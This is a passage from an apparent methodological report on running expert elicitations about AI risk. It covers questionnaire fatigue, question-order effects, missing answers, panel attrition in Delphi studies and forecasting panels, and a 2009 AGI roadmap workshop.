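The regression cannot show that length caused the losses, and Gargon and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Larger panels may have done worse because of how organisers recruited them. Teams with small panels wrote to people directly, while some teams with large panels relied on appeals through a charity or professional body. There is some independent evidence for the effect of length. Gargon and colleagues cite a Cochrane review in which people were more likely to respond to shorter questionnaires.

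The figure of 1.4 points probably understates the effect in an AI elicitation. It covers only people the organisers had invited to a second round of voting, most of whom had already shown that they could tolerate the form, and it leaves out anyone who looked at the first questionnaire and gave up. Each item also took far less effort than one of SaferAI's judgments, because people in this kind of study typically rate the importance of an outcome on a nine-point scale.

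### Signs of fatigue

Organisers can check the answers of experts who stay for the usual signs of fatigue, but each sign can also have a harmless cause.

| Possible sign of fatigue | Other explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons get shorter | The expert has already made the point | Whether later reasons refer back to earlier ones |
| The same number appears many times | The expert thinks the answer really is the same | Whether a written reason says so |
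| More round numbers, such as 30% or 50% | The later questions allow less precision | The same expert's answers to similar early questions |
| Every range has the same width | The expert has used a rule of thumb throughout | Whether the habit began partway through |
| Answers come faster | Practice | Whether the reasons get worse at the same time |
| Blanks increase late in the form | The later questions are harder | What happens when the order changes |

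SaferAI's researchers noticed two odd sets of answers among their nine experts. One expert gave identical estimates for a factor at all five levels of AI capability. Another gave a value one third of the baseline, the figure for attackers without AI, as if they had not seen it. Tired people make such mistakes, but the first expert may have believed that success on the benchmark tasks had no bearing on the factor. Some cybersecurity experts hold roughly that view, because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real attacks.

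An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, and should usually give a wider range between their lowest and highest values. For each expert, SaferAI calculated the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. SaferAI's researchers suggest that some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly while others may have been consistently overconfident or underconfident. An expert who had stopped thinking about the ranges would also have a correlation near zero, so a low correlation is a reason to read that person's answers closely rather than discard them.

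Planting errors is a more direct test of attention. Murray and colleagues did this with one expert who was reviewing their baseline figures. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities, along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the reviewer might have been less alert after 150 probabilities than after twelve. Organisers who try this on a whole panel risk annoying people whose goodwill they need.

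Experts may skip a question because they are tired, don't know enough or dislike the question, and organisers should respond differently to each. They can separate tiredness from the other two by varying the question order between experts. If 10% of experts skip a question when it is among the first ten and 25% skip it when it is among the last ten, the extra 15 points come from its position. If 25% skip it wherever it appears, the problem lies in the question or in what the experts know. Lack of knowledge should vary with people's backgrounds, so that economists skip the questions on malware and security engineers skip those on wages. An expert who thinks a question is misguided may know the subject very well, and is more likely to say so in a comment.

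### A two-hour workshop

SaferAI's earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, had few questions but very little time. Experts met online for two hours and estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the help of an AI model. They did this for five benchmark tasks, each time assuming the task was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it.

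Of the 20 experts invited to the study behind *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 11 accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every task. The researchers removed two experts' answers because later conversations confirmed that both had misread the question. The raw estimates printed in the paper cover the remaining seven people, two of whom answered only the first two tasks. The averages for the third and fourth tasks therefore come from five people, a quarter of those invited.

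The early departures seem to have made little difference. The two people who left had given final estimates of 41% and 28% for the second task. Excluding them raises the average for that task from 35.6% to 36.0%.

Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Among the five who stayed and whose answers counted, the average final estimates for the first four tasks were 27%, 36%, 35% and 48%. They did not simply add a few points at every step, since the average hardly changed between the second and third tasks, although the fastest human team had needed 42 minutes for the second and 123 minutes for the third. The order may still have contributed to the jump at the fourth task, which several experts described as a different level of complexity. Everyone saw the tasks in the same order, so the study cannot separate the effect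 of order from that of complexity.

The lack of time is easier to see in the experts' comments. One estimated 60% for the fourth task, while admitting "I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". If the form had had nowhere to record that doubt, this 60% would have looked like any other estimate. Several participants asked for details missing from the question, such as how good the victim's defences were and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or just once. For their later method, Murray and colleagues settled the last point by telling experts to assume that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

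The missing reasons in this workshop show why blanks need careful reading. One expert gave no reasons for the first four tasks. Another gave none for the first two but explained their estimates for the next two. Neither pattern suggests an expert who started well and then got tired.

### The order of questions

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence on question order. Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, sent a Delphi questionnaire on surgery for oesophageal cancer to 130 patients and 96 health professionals. Of its 68 items, 38 concerned quality of life after leaving hospital and 30 were clinical. Half of each group received the quality-of-life items first, and the other half the clinical items.

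Among the professionals, 83% returned the form when the quality-of-life items came first, but only 52% when the clinical items did. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 to 49 points, so the true effect could be much smaller but is unlikely to be zero. The researchers then sent a reminder to the group that got the clinical items first, which raised its response rate to 65%. Patients responded at almost the same rate with either order (91% and 88%), perhaps because they had already signed a consent form.

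The order of the items also changed people's answers. The typical patient rated 66% of the quality-of-life items as essential when these came first, and 90% when they followed the clinical items. Patients rated about 97% of the clinical items as essential in either position. Apparently, patients who had just called nearly everything essential went on doing so, which researchers call a consistency effect. Only items that enough people rated highly went through to the next round. Based on the patients' ratings, 18 of the 68 items would have gone through under one order but not the other, and based on the professionals' ratings, 20 would have. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since each order had only 31 to 59 respondents per group.

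Brookes and colleagues found large order effects in postal questionnaires, although *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide to this kind of study, mentions an argument that order should matter little in written surveys because people have longer to think. Nobody has run the same trial on a panel of AI experts, but these panels also answer many related items on a scale that each person has to interpret. SaferAI's researchers suspect something similar happened in their larger study, where showing each expert all the task descriptions at once may have encouraged estimates that rose steadily from the easiest task to the hardest.

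### A Delphi study with many blanks

In their 2020 Delphi study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues let people answer as few items as they liked, to keep them in the panel. They were studying which questions and methods researchers should prioritise when forecasting AI progress. They could identify only 32 suitable experts and emailed all of them. Six answered the four opening questions within five days, and nine more answered after a reminder, for a total of 15.

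Four facilitators merged the answers into a list of 39 research questions and 29 methods, then invited the panel to discuss it anonymously in a shared document. They made this stage optional to avoid losing people, and it drew only two minor comments. They then sent the experts a spreadsheet for rating each item from 1 to 5 on both importance and feasibility. Five people filled it in within five days and seven more after a reminder, so 12 of the 15 took part in the second round.

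A copying error left one question out of the spreadsheet, so it received no ratings. The question, "What are the most important forecasting targets?", was the first on the list and the parent of a group of others. The facilitators had ordered the groups mainly by how many first-round answers related to them, so this was probably one of the panel's main interests. The spreadsheet still had 38 questions and 29 methods, and an expert who completed the whole form would have given 134 ratings.

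Few of the 12 experts can have rated every item. Each question received between 7 and 11 ratings, and each method between 2 and 9. The experts gave about three-quarters of the importance ratings they could have given for the questions, but only about half of those for the methods. Fatigue alone may not explain this difference. The methods came after the questions in the published lists, but the last method, literature review, received 8 importance ratings, while statistical modelling, near the top of the methods, received 5.

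Three methods received only two ratings each. Two of them, "statistical forecasting techniques" and "judgmental forecasting techniques", appeared above long lists of more specific methods, so many experts probably mistook them for headings. The third was item response theory, a family of statistical models that can describe what an AI system is able to do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think many respondents did not understand the term. A confusing layout and an unfamiliar term therefore explain the worst gaps better than tiredness does.

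The gaps make the ranking of methods unreliable. Hybrid methods, which combine statistics with human judgment, came first for importance with an average of 4.52, but only six people had rated them. Identifying clear forecasting targets came second, with an average of 4.29 from seven people. The difference of 0.23 is smaller than the first average's standard error of about 0.34.

The panel also differed from the experts who did not respond. All 17 nonrespondents had published on the topic, but five of the 15 respondents had not. Those five were practitioners who worked on forecasting platforms such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. So 10 of the 27 published experts (37%) took part, compared with all five practitioners. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners seem to be over-represented, but judge from the nonrespondents' published work that the broad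 results would have been similar. The ratings give some support for this. Prediction markets averaged 3.18 for importance and forecasting tournaments 2.99, both well below the average of 3.64 for all methods, even though practitioners might have been expected to promote their own tools.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the blank answers caused more trouble than they had expected, and that they didn't do enough to deal with them. They still believe that keeping 80% of the panel for the second round was "worth the challenges that these missing values posed", but concede that nobody can know how many people would have stayed if every question had been compulsory. Keeping 80% is not unusual. Most of the health studies that Gargon and colleagues examined did at least as well, and Saeri and colleagues kept 79% of a much larger panel.

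The number of ratings is a better test than the number of people. The 12 respondents left so many blanks that they produced an average of about six importance ratings per method and nine per question. A compulsory form would have produced at least as many if nine of the 15 had completed it, and seven would have been enough for the methods. But some of the compulsory ratings would have been guesses about methods the expert had never heard of, and the survey would have lost the well-informed ratings of anyone who quit.

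Accepting partial answers was therefore reasonable, especially for a research agenda, where an imprecise average does limited harm. The bigger mistake was not asking experts why they skipped items. As a result, Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether an expert who left an item blank was tired, did not know the answer or thought the item was badly worded.

### Reducing the load

Before writing a questionnaire, organisers can estimate how much time experts will realistically give and work out how many questions fit in it, which will probably lead them to ask fewer. If nine experts each offer three hours, and each judgment takes 20 minutes to make and 10 to revise, they can make six judgments each, or 54 in total. That would be about one judgment per question for SaferAI's 50 questions.

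A pilot shows whether the assumed completion times are right. Two or three people from outside the panel should be timed completing the entire form, because testing only the first page won't show whether people tire by the tenth. They should also check the form against the list of items it is supposed to contain. That check would probably have caught the question missing from the 2020 study, and might have caught the headings that experts did not rate. *The COMET Handbook* recommends involving future participants in the design and the pilot. It adds, on anecdotal evidence, that even health professionals prefer everyday language to technical terms. A larger pilot can compare question formats. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, randomly assigned panellists to rate or rank priorities for heart care, and recorded how long this took and how difficult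 people found it.

Reducing the number of levels saves more time than trimming the wording. With three levels of AI capability instead of five, SaferAI's model would need 30 judgments and the time would fall from 25 hours to 15, but the researchers would have to estimate the levels in between. Murray and colleagues already do some of this by picking about five tasks, spread across the range of difficulty, from a benchmark that may have many more. Leaving out levels is risky where opinion changes suddenly. In the two-hour workshop, the average rose by 13 points between the third and fourth tasks. Without the fourth, the organisers would not have known where the rise began.

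In a large survey, organisers can divide the questions among the respondents, as AI Impacts does, and still get plenty of answers to each. In a panel of nine, giving each expert half the questions would leave only four or five answers per question and make the standard error of each average about 40% larger. Murray and colleagues also have reason to keep the same experts for a whole model, because estimating one factor helps people estimate the others. SaferAI's calculation also depends on each expert answering every question, since each run of its simulation takes all the factors from a single expert. Splitting the questions would force the researchers to combine one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

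Asking experts to rate only their own field is probably the best remedy when a questionnaire covers several specialisms. It removes the questions they are least able to answer and reduces the number of answers they must give. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, someone who rated all 24 risks, under both assumptions and at all five levels of harm, would have entered 240 numbers in a single round, compared with 60 for someone who rated six risks. To see whether specialists are unusually worried about their own subject, organisers can ask everyone to rate one or two risks outside their field.

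Breaks are easy to allow. Murray and colleagues let experts make both rounds of estimates in their own time over a longer period, partly to prevent fatigue. This seems sensible, although they did not compare it with a single long session. At 20 minutes per judgment, five judgments take an hour and 40 minutes, which is about as much as anyone should attempt in one sitting. The form needs to save people's answers so that they can return to it. However, long gaps leave more time for the news to change between answers.

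Brookes and colleagues recommend that organisers consider putting items in random order. Earlier questions still influence later ones, but random order spreads that influence across the items instead of always favouring the same ones. It works poorly with nine experts, because chance can easily leave one item near the end for most of them. Two fixed orders, one the reverse of the other, are then more practical. *The COMET Handbook* cites advice to put general questions before specific ones and to group questions by topic. Organisers who follow this advice need to vary only the order of the topics and of the specific questions within each topic.

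Every question should have a "don't know" option that is separate from leaving it blank. Two more boxes, "outside my field" and "I disagree with the question", take a second to tick and help to identify the three causes that the 2020 study could not tell apart. Some experts will tick "don't know" to finish the form faster, so organisers should check whether its use increases towards the end. The option is needed even in SaferAI's four-number format, which lets people express doubt by giving a wide range. Without it, an economist who has never heard of an attack technique could give the same answer as a security engineer who has judged the attack and thinks its chance of success could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

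## Keeping experts from round to round

Each extra round gives experts another chance to drop out. Delphi studies and forecasting panels need the same people to answer repeatedly, because otherwise nobody can tell what they learned from one another. Dropout therefore harms these studies more than it harms a one-off survey.

### Why experts leave

Lack of time is the obvious reason experts drop out, and they often learn how long a study takes only by completing the first round. The Forecasting Research Institute tells members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a survey about once a month, to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 44 minutes for each of the first three surveys. The timer stopped whenever experts left the page, even to look something up, so the real figure was probably higher. An expert who had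 set aside half an hour may decline the next survey.

A long gap between rounds makes it harder for experts to return. They change jobs, go on leave or lose the email, and an academic who joins an AI company may need the new employer's permission to continue. Experts also forget how the questionnaire works. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the scale for rating harm had five levels, each with a description for ten kinds of harm, so after a month away an expert had 50 short definitions to remember or reread.

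Experts may also see no point in another round, because they have already given their answers and the new questionnaire looks much like the old one. They can reasonably ignore it unless the organisers explain what is new in it and who will use the results.

Some experts find the questions irritating. One of Saeri and colleagues' panellists wanted a separate category for people who are refused a loan or a job because of biased AI. The questionnaire did have a category for people indirectly affected by AI, which this expert had either overlooked or thought inadequate. Another panellist asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. Organisers can't easily fix such problems partway through, because answers from different rounds would no longer be comparable, so irritated experts get the same questions again a month later.

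Feedback can also be uncomfortable. An expert can see immediately from a histogram of the panel's ratings if hardly anyone agrees with them. They may feel pressure to conform, or doubt that anyone will take their answer seriously, and drop out. If many dissenters leave, the panel will seem to be reaching agreement when it is only losing the people who disagreed.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

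Saeri and colleagues recruited experts through their own database, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form and professional networks. They tracked 826 invitations, and the 163 people who accepted, all from the database or participants' nominations, made up about 60% of the final panel.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Feedback in the later rounds included an AI-generated summary of the experts' comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If the dropout rate was constant, about 11% left between each round and the next.

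This is good retention for such a demanding questionnaire. For each risk in their field, experts filled in ten numbers on the severity of harm. They also rated how vulnerable and how responsible seven types of actor were, such as AI developers and governments, and how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. That makes 38 entries per risk. On average, panellists claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks, so someone who rated all of their own would have made:

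8.4 risks × 38 entries ≈ 320 entries

The total would have been 912 without the rule that experts rate only their own fields. Saeri and colleagues kept the list at 24 risks because they thought dividing the risks more finely would have made the work too much for people to sustain over three rounds.

They also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This probably helped a lot, since typing 320 entries again in October and November would have been tedious, but it also meant an expert could reach the end without reconsidering anything. An unchanged rating might mean that the expert had read the other arguments and rejected them, or had clicked through to the last page. Organisers who pre-fill answers could record which items experts open, or ask them to confirm a few of the most important ratings.

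Many panellists became co-authors. The report has 188 authors, five of whom formed the core research team. If the other 183 all served on the panel, two-thirds of its members are authors. The acknowledgements list another 54 experts. The published methods do not specify whether people had to finish all three rounds to become authors, so it is hard to know how much the offer of authorship contributed to the 79%.

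Besides the possible bias from self-nomination, Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel was not geographically representative, with 79% from Europe or North America. But the regional breakdown covers only 211 people, 167 of them from those two continents. Depending on where the other 61 panelists live, the true share could be anywhere from 61% to 84%. The number with no recorded region is close to the number who left (58), which would make sense if the question came late in the study, but the researchers do not explain the gap.

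Attrition is a bigger concern for risks with fewer experts. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm. If they left at the same rate as everyone else, about 27 would have remained at the end, and losing the views of a few people could noticeably change the average. Transparency had 163 experts, so many more would have to leave to have the same effect.

### Four months of forecasting

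The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament kept people working for longer, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does the start of this account. The correct split appears to be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, because 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

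Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the format as a team competition with cash prizes. Teams may help keep participants because those who leave let their teammates down, although a quarrelsome team could make people more likely to leave.

Surveys before and after the tournament included the same questions about catastrophic pathogens, which gives a partial view of attrition. Of the 89 superforecasters who answered beforehand, 73 (82%) answered again afterwards, compared with 7 of the 14 specialists in biological risk (50%). Some of those who didn't answer again may have finished the tournament but skipped the last survey. The specialists' rate is very uncertain because there were only 14 of them, but a gap this wide would be unusual if both groups were equally likely to drop out.

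Superforecasters may stay because they enjoy forecasting and have already completed long tournaments. Specialists have other work, and much of this tournament was outside their field. A biologist who joined to discuss pandemics also had to read about nuclear war and AI.

Uneven losses like these can shift a pooled result. In the pathogen surveys, specialists made up 14% of respondents beforehand and 9% afterwards. If AI specialists, who were more pessimistic than superforecasters, also left faster, a combined estimate of AI risk would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. Giving a separate median for each group avoids this, but one or two answers can move a median of seven people.

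The loss of specialists might matter less for short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It is not yet known whether this also holds for their forecasts for 2100, on which the two groups disagreed much more.

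Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had moved the other's views much after four months of discussion. If organisers mainly want a probability from each group, they may lose participants in later stages while the numbers barely change. The extra months make more sense if they want a record of the arguments and of why people rejected them.

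### A monthly panel

LEAP requires less work at a time but runs for much longer. It began in June 2025, and the institute plans to run it every month for at least three years. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and experts give written reasons for their answers. At 44 minutes a month, an expert would spend about 26 hours on it over three years. That is close to the 25 hours estimated earlier for two rounds of SaferAI's ransomware model, but spread over 36 months instead of one.

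The table below compares how many people answered LEAP's second survey (*Wave 2*, 2025) with how many had completed at least one of the first three.

| Group | Completed at least one survey | Answered the second | Median time per survey | Pay per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 (83%) | 44 minutes (all experts) | $166.67 |
| Industry staff | 76 | 57 (75%) | as above | $166.67 |
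| Economists | 68 | 60 (88%) | as above | $166.67 |
| Policy staff | 119 | 97 (82%) | as above | $166.67 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 (97%) | 90 minutes | $83.33 |
| General public | about 1,400 | 1,022 (73%) | 29 minutes | $8 |

Overall, 277 of the 339 experts (82%) answered the second survey. Industry staff, who are also among the hardest to recruit, had the lowest response rate of the four professions, though the difference was only a few people.

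*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second surveys, and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the 277 experts in the table. At most 339 could have completed the first survey, so a fall to 277 would be no more than 18%. The reported figure may be higher because it counts people who left the second survey unfinished as lost. Either way, attrition slowed sharply after the second survey, so organisers with limited time for personal follow-up should probably spend it between the first two rounds.

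Over a longer period, the panel has retained its members fairly well. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of the original questions in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and eighth surveys. The first three surveys drew 339 experts and 60 superforecasters in total, so at most 399 people completed the first. At least 66% of those who did were still taking part about ten months later.

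This retention came after heavy losses at recruitment. The institute's lists contained about 4,000 experts, 280 of whom (7%) completed at least one survey. The rest of the panel came through other routes, including referrals. An invitation to answer surveys every month for years may put off people who would have completed one survey and then left. If so, some of the attrition happens at recruitment instead, where the retention rate doesn't count it.

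The institute has also organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Saeri and colleagues suggest the same approach for disagreements that their Delphi study could not resolve.

Attrition is especially damaging in an adversarial collaboration. A panel of 100 can lose three people and continue much as before, but if three people leave one side of a debate with five on each, the discussion becomes one-sided and the two who remain have to do most of the arguing. The format also has an advantage for retention, because participants know from the start that half the group will disagree with them, and nobody is a lone dissenter if the organisers recruit both sides in similar numbers.

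### Do dissenters leave first?

The AI panels provide little direct evidence that dissenters are more likely to leave, though the idea is plausible. The two people who left SaferAI's two-hour workshop early made little difference to its average, but they are too few to settle the question. In the tournament and LEAP, some groups left faster than others, but neither study shows whether people with unusual views left faster than the rest of their group.

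Differences in dropout between professions seem to matter little in LEAP. Between the second and third surveys, completions fell by 7.2% among policy staff and by 1.7% among economists. But the professions gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences, so losing more policy staff than economists would barely affect the average. Uneven dropout would be a greater concern in a panel of safety researchers and industry engineers, whose opinions differ more.

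Saeri and colleagues published experts' comments from the second and third rounds, including some from people who disagreed with the majority. The panel thought that developers of general-purpose AI bore much more responsibility than users. One expert argued the opposite, comparing developers to knife manufacturers, and dismissed a rival view in the comments as "a mere hand-waving argument". Another was surprised that so few panellists saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts. Seeing the majority's view evidently prompted these experts to argue with it. But only people who returned for at least one more round could leave such comments, so the comments can't show how many others dropped out after seeing the feedback.

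A better test would compare the first-round answers of the 58 experts who left with those of the 214 who stayed. Saeri and colleagues report no such comparison, although they have made the study's data public. It could detect only a fairly large difference. Suppose 20% of the panel held a minority view on some question that everyone answered. The 95% margin of error for the difference between leavers and stayers would be about:

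1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/58 + 1/214)) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percentage points

The test would probably miss a difference even if minority views were ten percentage points more common among the leavers. For environmental harm, with perhaps 7 leavers and 27 stayers, the margin of error is about 33 points. Combining the results for many risks would help, but they would not be independent because the same people rated several of the risks.

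Even a clear difference would not prove that feedback drove people away. Experts with unusual answers may have misread the scale, worked in a distant field or disliked the study from the start. Survey software can help separate these explanations, because it can easily record who opened the second questionnaire. Experts in a Delphi study first see the panel's answers there, so anyone who never opened it cannot have left because of those answers. With a large enough panel, organisers could also give a randomly chosen half of the experts the written arguments without the histogram, and check whether dissenters in that half are more likely to return.

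A small difference in attrition between dissenters and other experts can create an apparent consensus. One of Saeri and colleagues' conditions for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility was that at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median. Imagine 100 experts, 86 of whom give ratings within that range in the first round. If 13 of these leave, along with 6 of the 14 dissenters, the final round has 73 people near the median and 8 further away. Agreement has risen from 86% to just over 90%, which meets the condition even though nobody has changed a rating. Overall retention would be 81%, slightly higher than in the real study.

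### What helps people stay

Reminders take little effort, and there is good evidence that they work. In the small Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, most of the second-round ratings arrived only after a reminder. Some of those experts would have answered anyway, but without reminders the study could easily have lost half its panel. A reminder also seems to have brought in responses from some of the health professionals who had ignored the less popular version of Brookes and colleagues' questionnaire. Reminders probably reduce bias, because the keenest experts reply without them. A short personal message that mentions the expert's earlier answers is likely to work better than a fourth automated reminder, and organisers should stop once someone has said no.

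Paying people makes them more likely to start, as the AI Impacts trial showed, but there is weaker evidence that it keeps them. LEAP pays experts the equivalent of about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56, yet superforecasters were more likely to answer the second survey. The groups differ in too many ways for this to show that money is unimportant, but interest in the task evidently matters a lot. If all 339 experts completed 12 surveys a year, their fees would total $678,000, so it would be worth testing the effect of paying randomly chosen members different amounts.

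Pay can also affect who stays. A fixed fee means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer, and some employers may not let their staff accept it. A large bonus for finishing encourages people to stay, but also to rush through the last round. LEAP pays for each completed survey and offers separate prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations, which gives people some reason to take care.

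Attrition can affect who wins prizes for accuracy. LEAP asks its members to forecast some of the panel's own future opinions, such as what share of the experts will agree in 2030 that AI systems have certain serious limitations. If sceptics have left by then, their absence will distort both the panel's opinion and the measure of who forecast it correctly. Organisers can avoid this by deciding in advance whose answers will count, for example by weighting the professions in their original proportions.

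Co-authorship costs no money and may appeal to the academics and policy researchers who make up much of a typical AI panel, but it suits other experts less well. Company and government staff may need approval to put their names on a report, and dissenters may not want to sign one that contradicts their views. Saeri and colleagues, for example, call in their report for "urgent, concrete action" on AI risk, including regulation, which an expert who considers the risks exaggerated might not want to endorse. If experts suspect from the start that a report will reach such conclusions, the offer of co-authorship could attract those who already agree. Nobody has compared panels with and without co-authorship in this field, so its effect on retention is unknown. Organisers can reduce the bias by offering a choice of authorship, a named acknowledgement or anonymity, and by making clear that authors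 may publish a dissenting note.

The case for short gaps between rounds rests mostly on common sense. Saeri and colleagues left about a month, and LEAP does much the same. Both kept around 80% of their experts in the early stages, but neither tested a longer gap. A short gap leaves less time for people to change jobs, forget the definitions or change their answers because of the news. It also gives the organisers only a few weeks to summarise hundreds of comments. Automatic summaries make this feasible, but someone should check them, since an expert whose argument is misrepresented has another reason to leave. A gap can also be too short for busy people. LEAP kept its second survey open for four weeks, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, so anyone away for a fortnight in August could still take part.

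Readmitting people who have missed a round is probably the most neglected tactic. Suppose each expert has a 90% chance of answering any given round. If organisers drop everyone who misses one, 81% of the original panel will answer the third round (0.9 × 0.9). If they keep inviting everyone, 90% will. By the twelfth survey of a monthly panel, the figures would be 31% (0.9¹¹) and 90%. In practice, people who miss one survey are more likely to miss the next, so the benefit would be smaller. LEAP's payments suit readmitting people, because an expert who misses a month loses only that month's fee.

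Letting experts return after missing a round should also reduce bias, since it gives dissenters who skipped a round another chance to be heard. The main difficulty is that returning experts haven't seen all the arguments. The organisers can send them the feedback they missed, and report separately how many people answered the last round and how many answered every round.

Organisers can also recruit people with a record of finishing. LEAP drew most of its public sample from people who had been highly engaged in earlier projects lasting several weeks, and superforecasters have by definition completed many forecasts. This makes retention more predictable, but it can also bias the panel. Superforecasters expect slightly less AI progress than experts, so a panel that replaced departing experts with superforecasters would gradually give lower estimates. It is safer to replace an expert who leaves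 with someone from the same profession, and to keep the newcomer's answers separate when comparing rounds.

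## Getting a finished roadmap or scenario set out of a workshop

Workshops often fail to produce the promised roadmap or scenarios because the group can't agree or the task is too big for the time available.

### The 2009 roadmap

In October 2009 Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel held a weekend meeting at the University of Tennessee to work on a roadmap to human-level AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) reported the results two and a half years later and explained why the group had found it hard to begin. A technology roadmap usually shows a single series of steps from a known starting point to a desired result, but the participants had no agreed target, and different approaches to AGI started from different places. They eventually decided to follow human development from birth to adulthood. For the end point they chose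 a test proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which requires machines to be able to do most of the work that people do for pay.

They then drew a chart based on two theories of child development, with individual ability on one axis and engagement with other people and their culture on the other. On this chart they placed seven milestones:

- learning to play unfamiliar video games
- learning in a preschool
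- understanding stories and scenes
- working through a school reading curriculum
- attending high school as a virtual student
- making coffee in a stranger's house
- passing Nilsson's test

Participants had submitted scenarios for these milestones before the meeting. The group arranged them by the level of human development they required, but drew no routes between them.

The participants also listed 14 areas of competence, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and deliberately left them unordered. Researchers who modelled AI on child development often wanted to begin with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred to begin with language and inference. Adams and colleagues thought any fixed order would favour some approaches and discourage collaboration. They gave ten example tasks but left most of the tasks, the ways to measure performance and other work for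 later.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) gives a less favourable account, drawing on two later books by Goertzel. The aim, in Goertzel's words, was to measure progress along "an agreed upon path". Only 13 experts took part, all chosen because human-level AI (HLAI) was their main research topic. The experts agreed on very little and tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own research. The organisers ended up comparing the problem to a mountain with many routes to the top, where nobody can tell from below which is easiest.

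The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account written within days of the event, describes a more modest aim: to start the process and work out what kind of roadmap might be possible. By that standard, the meeting did fairly well. The organisers may have hoped for more than they told participants to expect, or Goertzel may have remembered the aim as more ambitious than it was.

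Gruetzemacher and Paradice blame the roadmapping method, and consider the workshop's failure the best evidence for trying a different one. This evidence is weak, because the failure of one method does not show that another would have worked. By then the participants had also given up on a single route and wanted to map several, but they still did not draw any. A method that allows many routes removes the need to choose between them, but somebody still has to decide which milestones lead to which.

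The choice of experts probably made agreement harder. Someone who has spent years on one design has good reason to believe that the route runs through it. But people from outside the field would have known less about the possible routes, and they might not have agreed on one either.

The main problem seems to have been the question itself. The participant who wrote for the Foresight Institute thought so, because nobody knew how intelligence works or which parts of it are essential. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, noted that full human-level AGI had some fairly obvious candidate tests, but that finding good tests of intermediate progress was a recurring difficulty. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reached much the same conclusion. A roadmap consists of intermediate steps, so the organisers had asked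 for what the field was least able to supply. The group did finish a set of challenges that researchers with different approaches could work on, and the workshop would have counted as a success if the organisers had promised only that.

The chart was less useful later because it had no routes between its milestones, so reaching one was little guide to how hard the others would be. Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated in 2019 that advances in video games and language had called more than half of the chart into question, but warned that it would be extreme to treat this as a realistic measure of progress.

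### Why maps outgrow the time available

A group that agrees on the question can still run out of time, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of items on the map. This is easiest to see in cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how each state of one factor would affect the chance of each state of another. Suppose there are 12 factors, such as the supply of chips or the strictness of regulation, and each can be low, medium or high. Each of the 12 can affect the 11 others, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states:

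12 × 11 × 9 = 1,188 judgments

At one minute per judgment, a group would need almost 20 hours. Removing factors and states shortens the work considerably.

| Factors | States of each | Judgments | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1,188 | 19 hours 48 minutes |
| 8 | 3 | 504 | 8 hours 24 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 224 | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| 6 | 2 | 120 | 2 hours |

Four groups could split the 1,188 judgments and finish in about five hours, if they didn't tire. Each judgment would then come from only a quarter of the panel, and experts in different groups might interpret the same factor differently.

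Scenario network mapping avoids going through every pair. Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, adapted it for AI and fitted its four sessions, about 16 hours in all, into two long days. They warn that groups of more than 20 can become chaotic. Experts first write recent AI milestones on sticky notes and vote on which matter most. They put each chosen note in the middle of a large sheet of paper, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The facilitator then guides the group in joining the sheets with ribbon.

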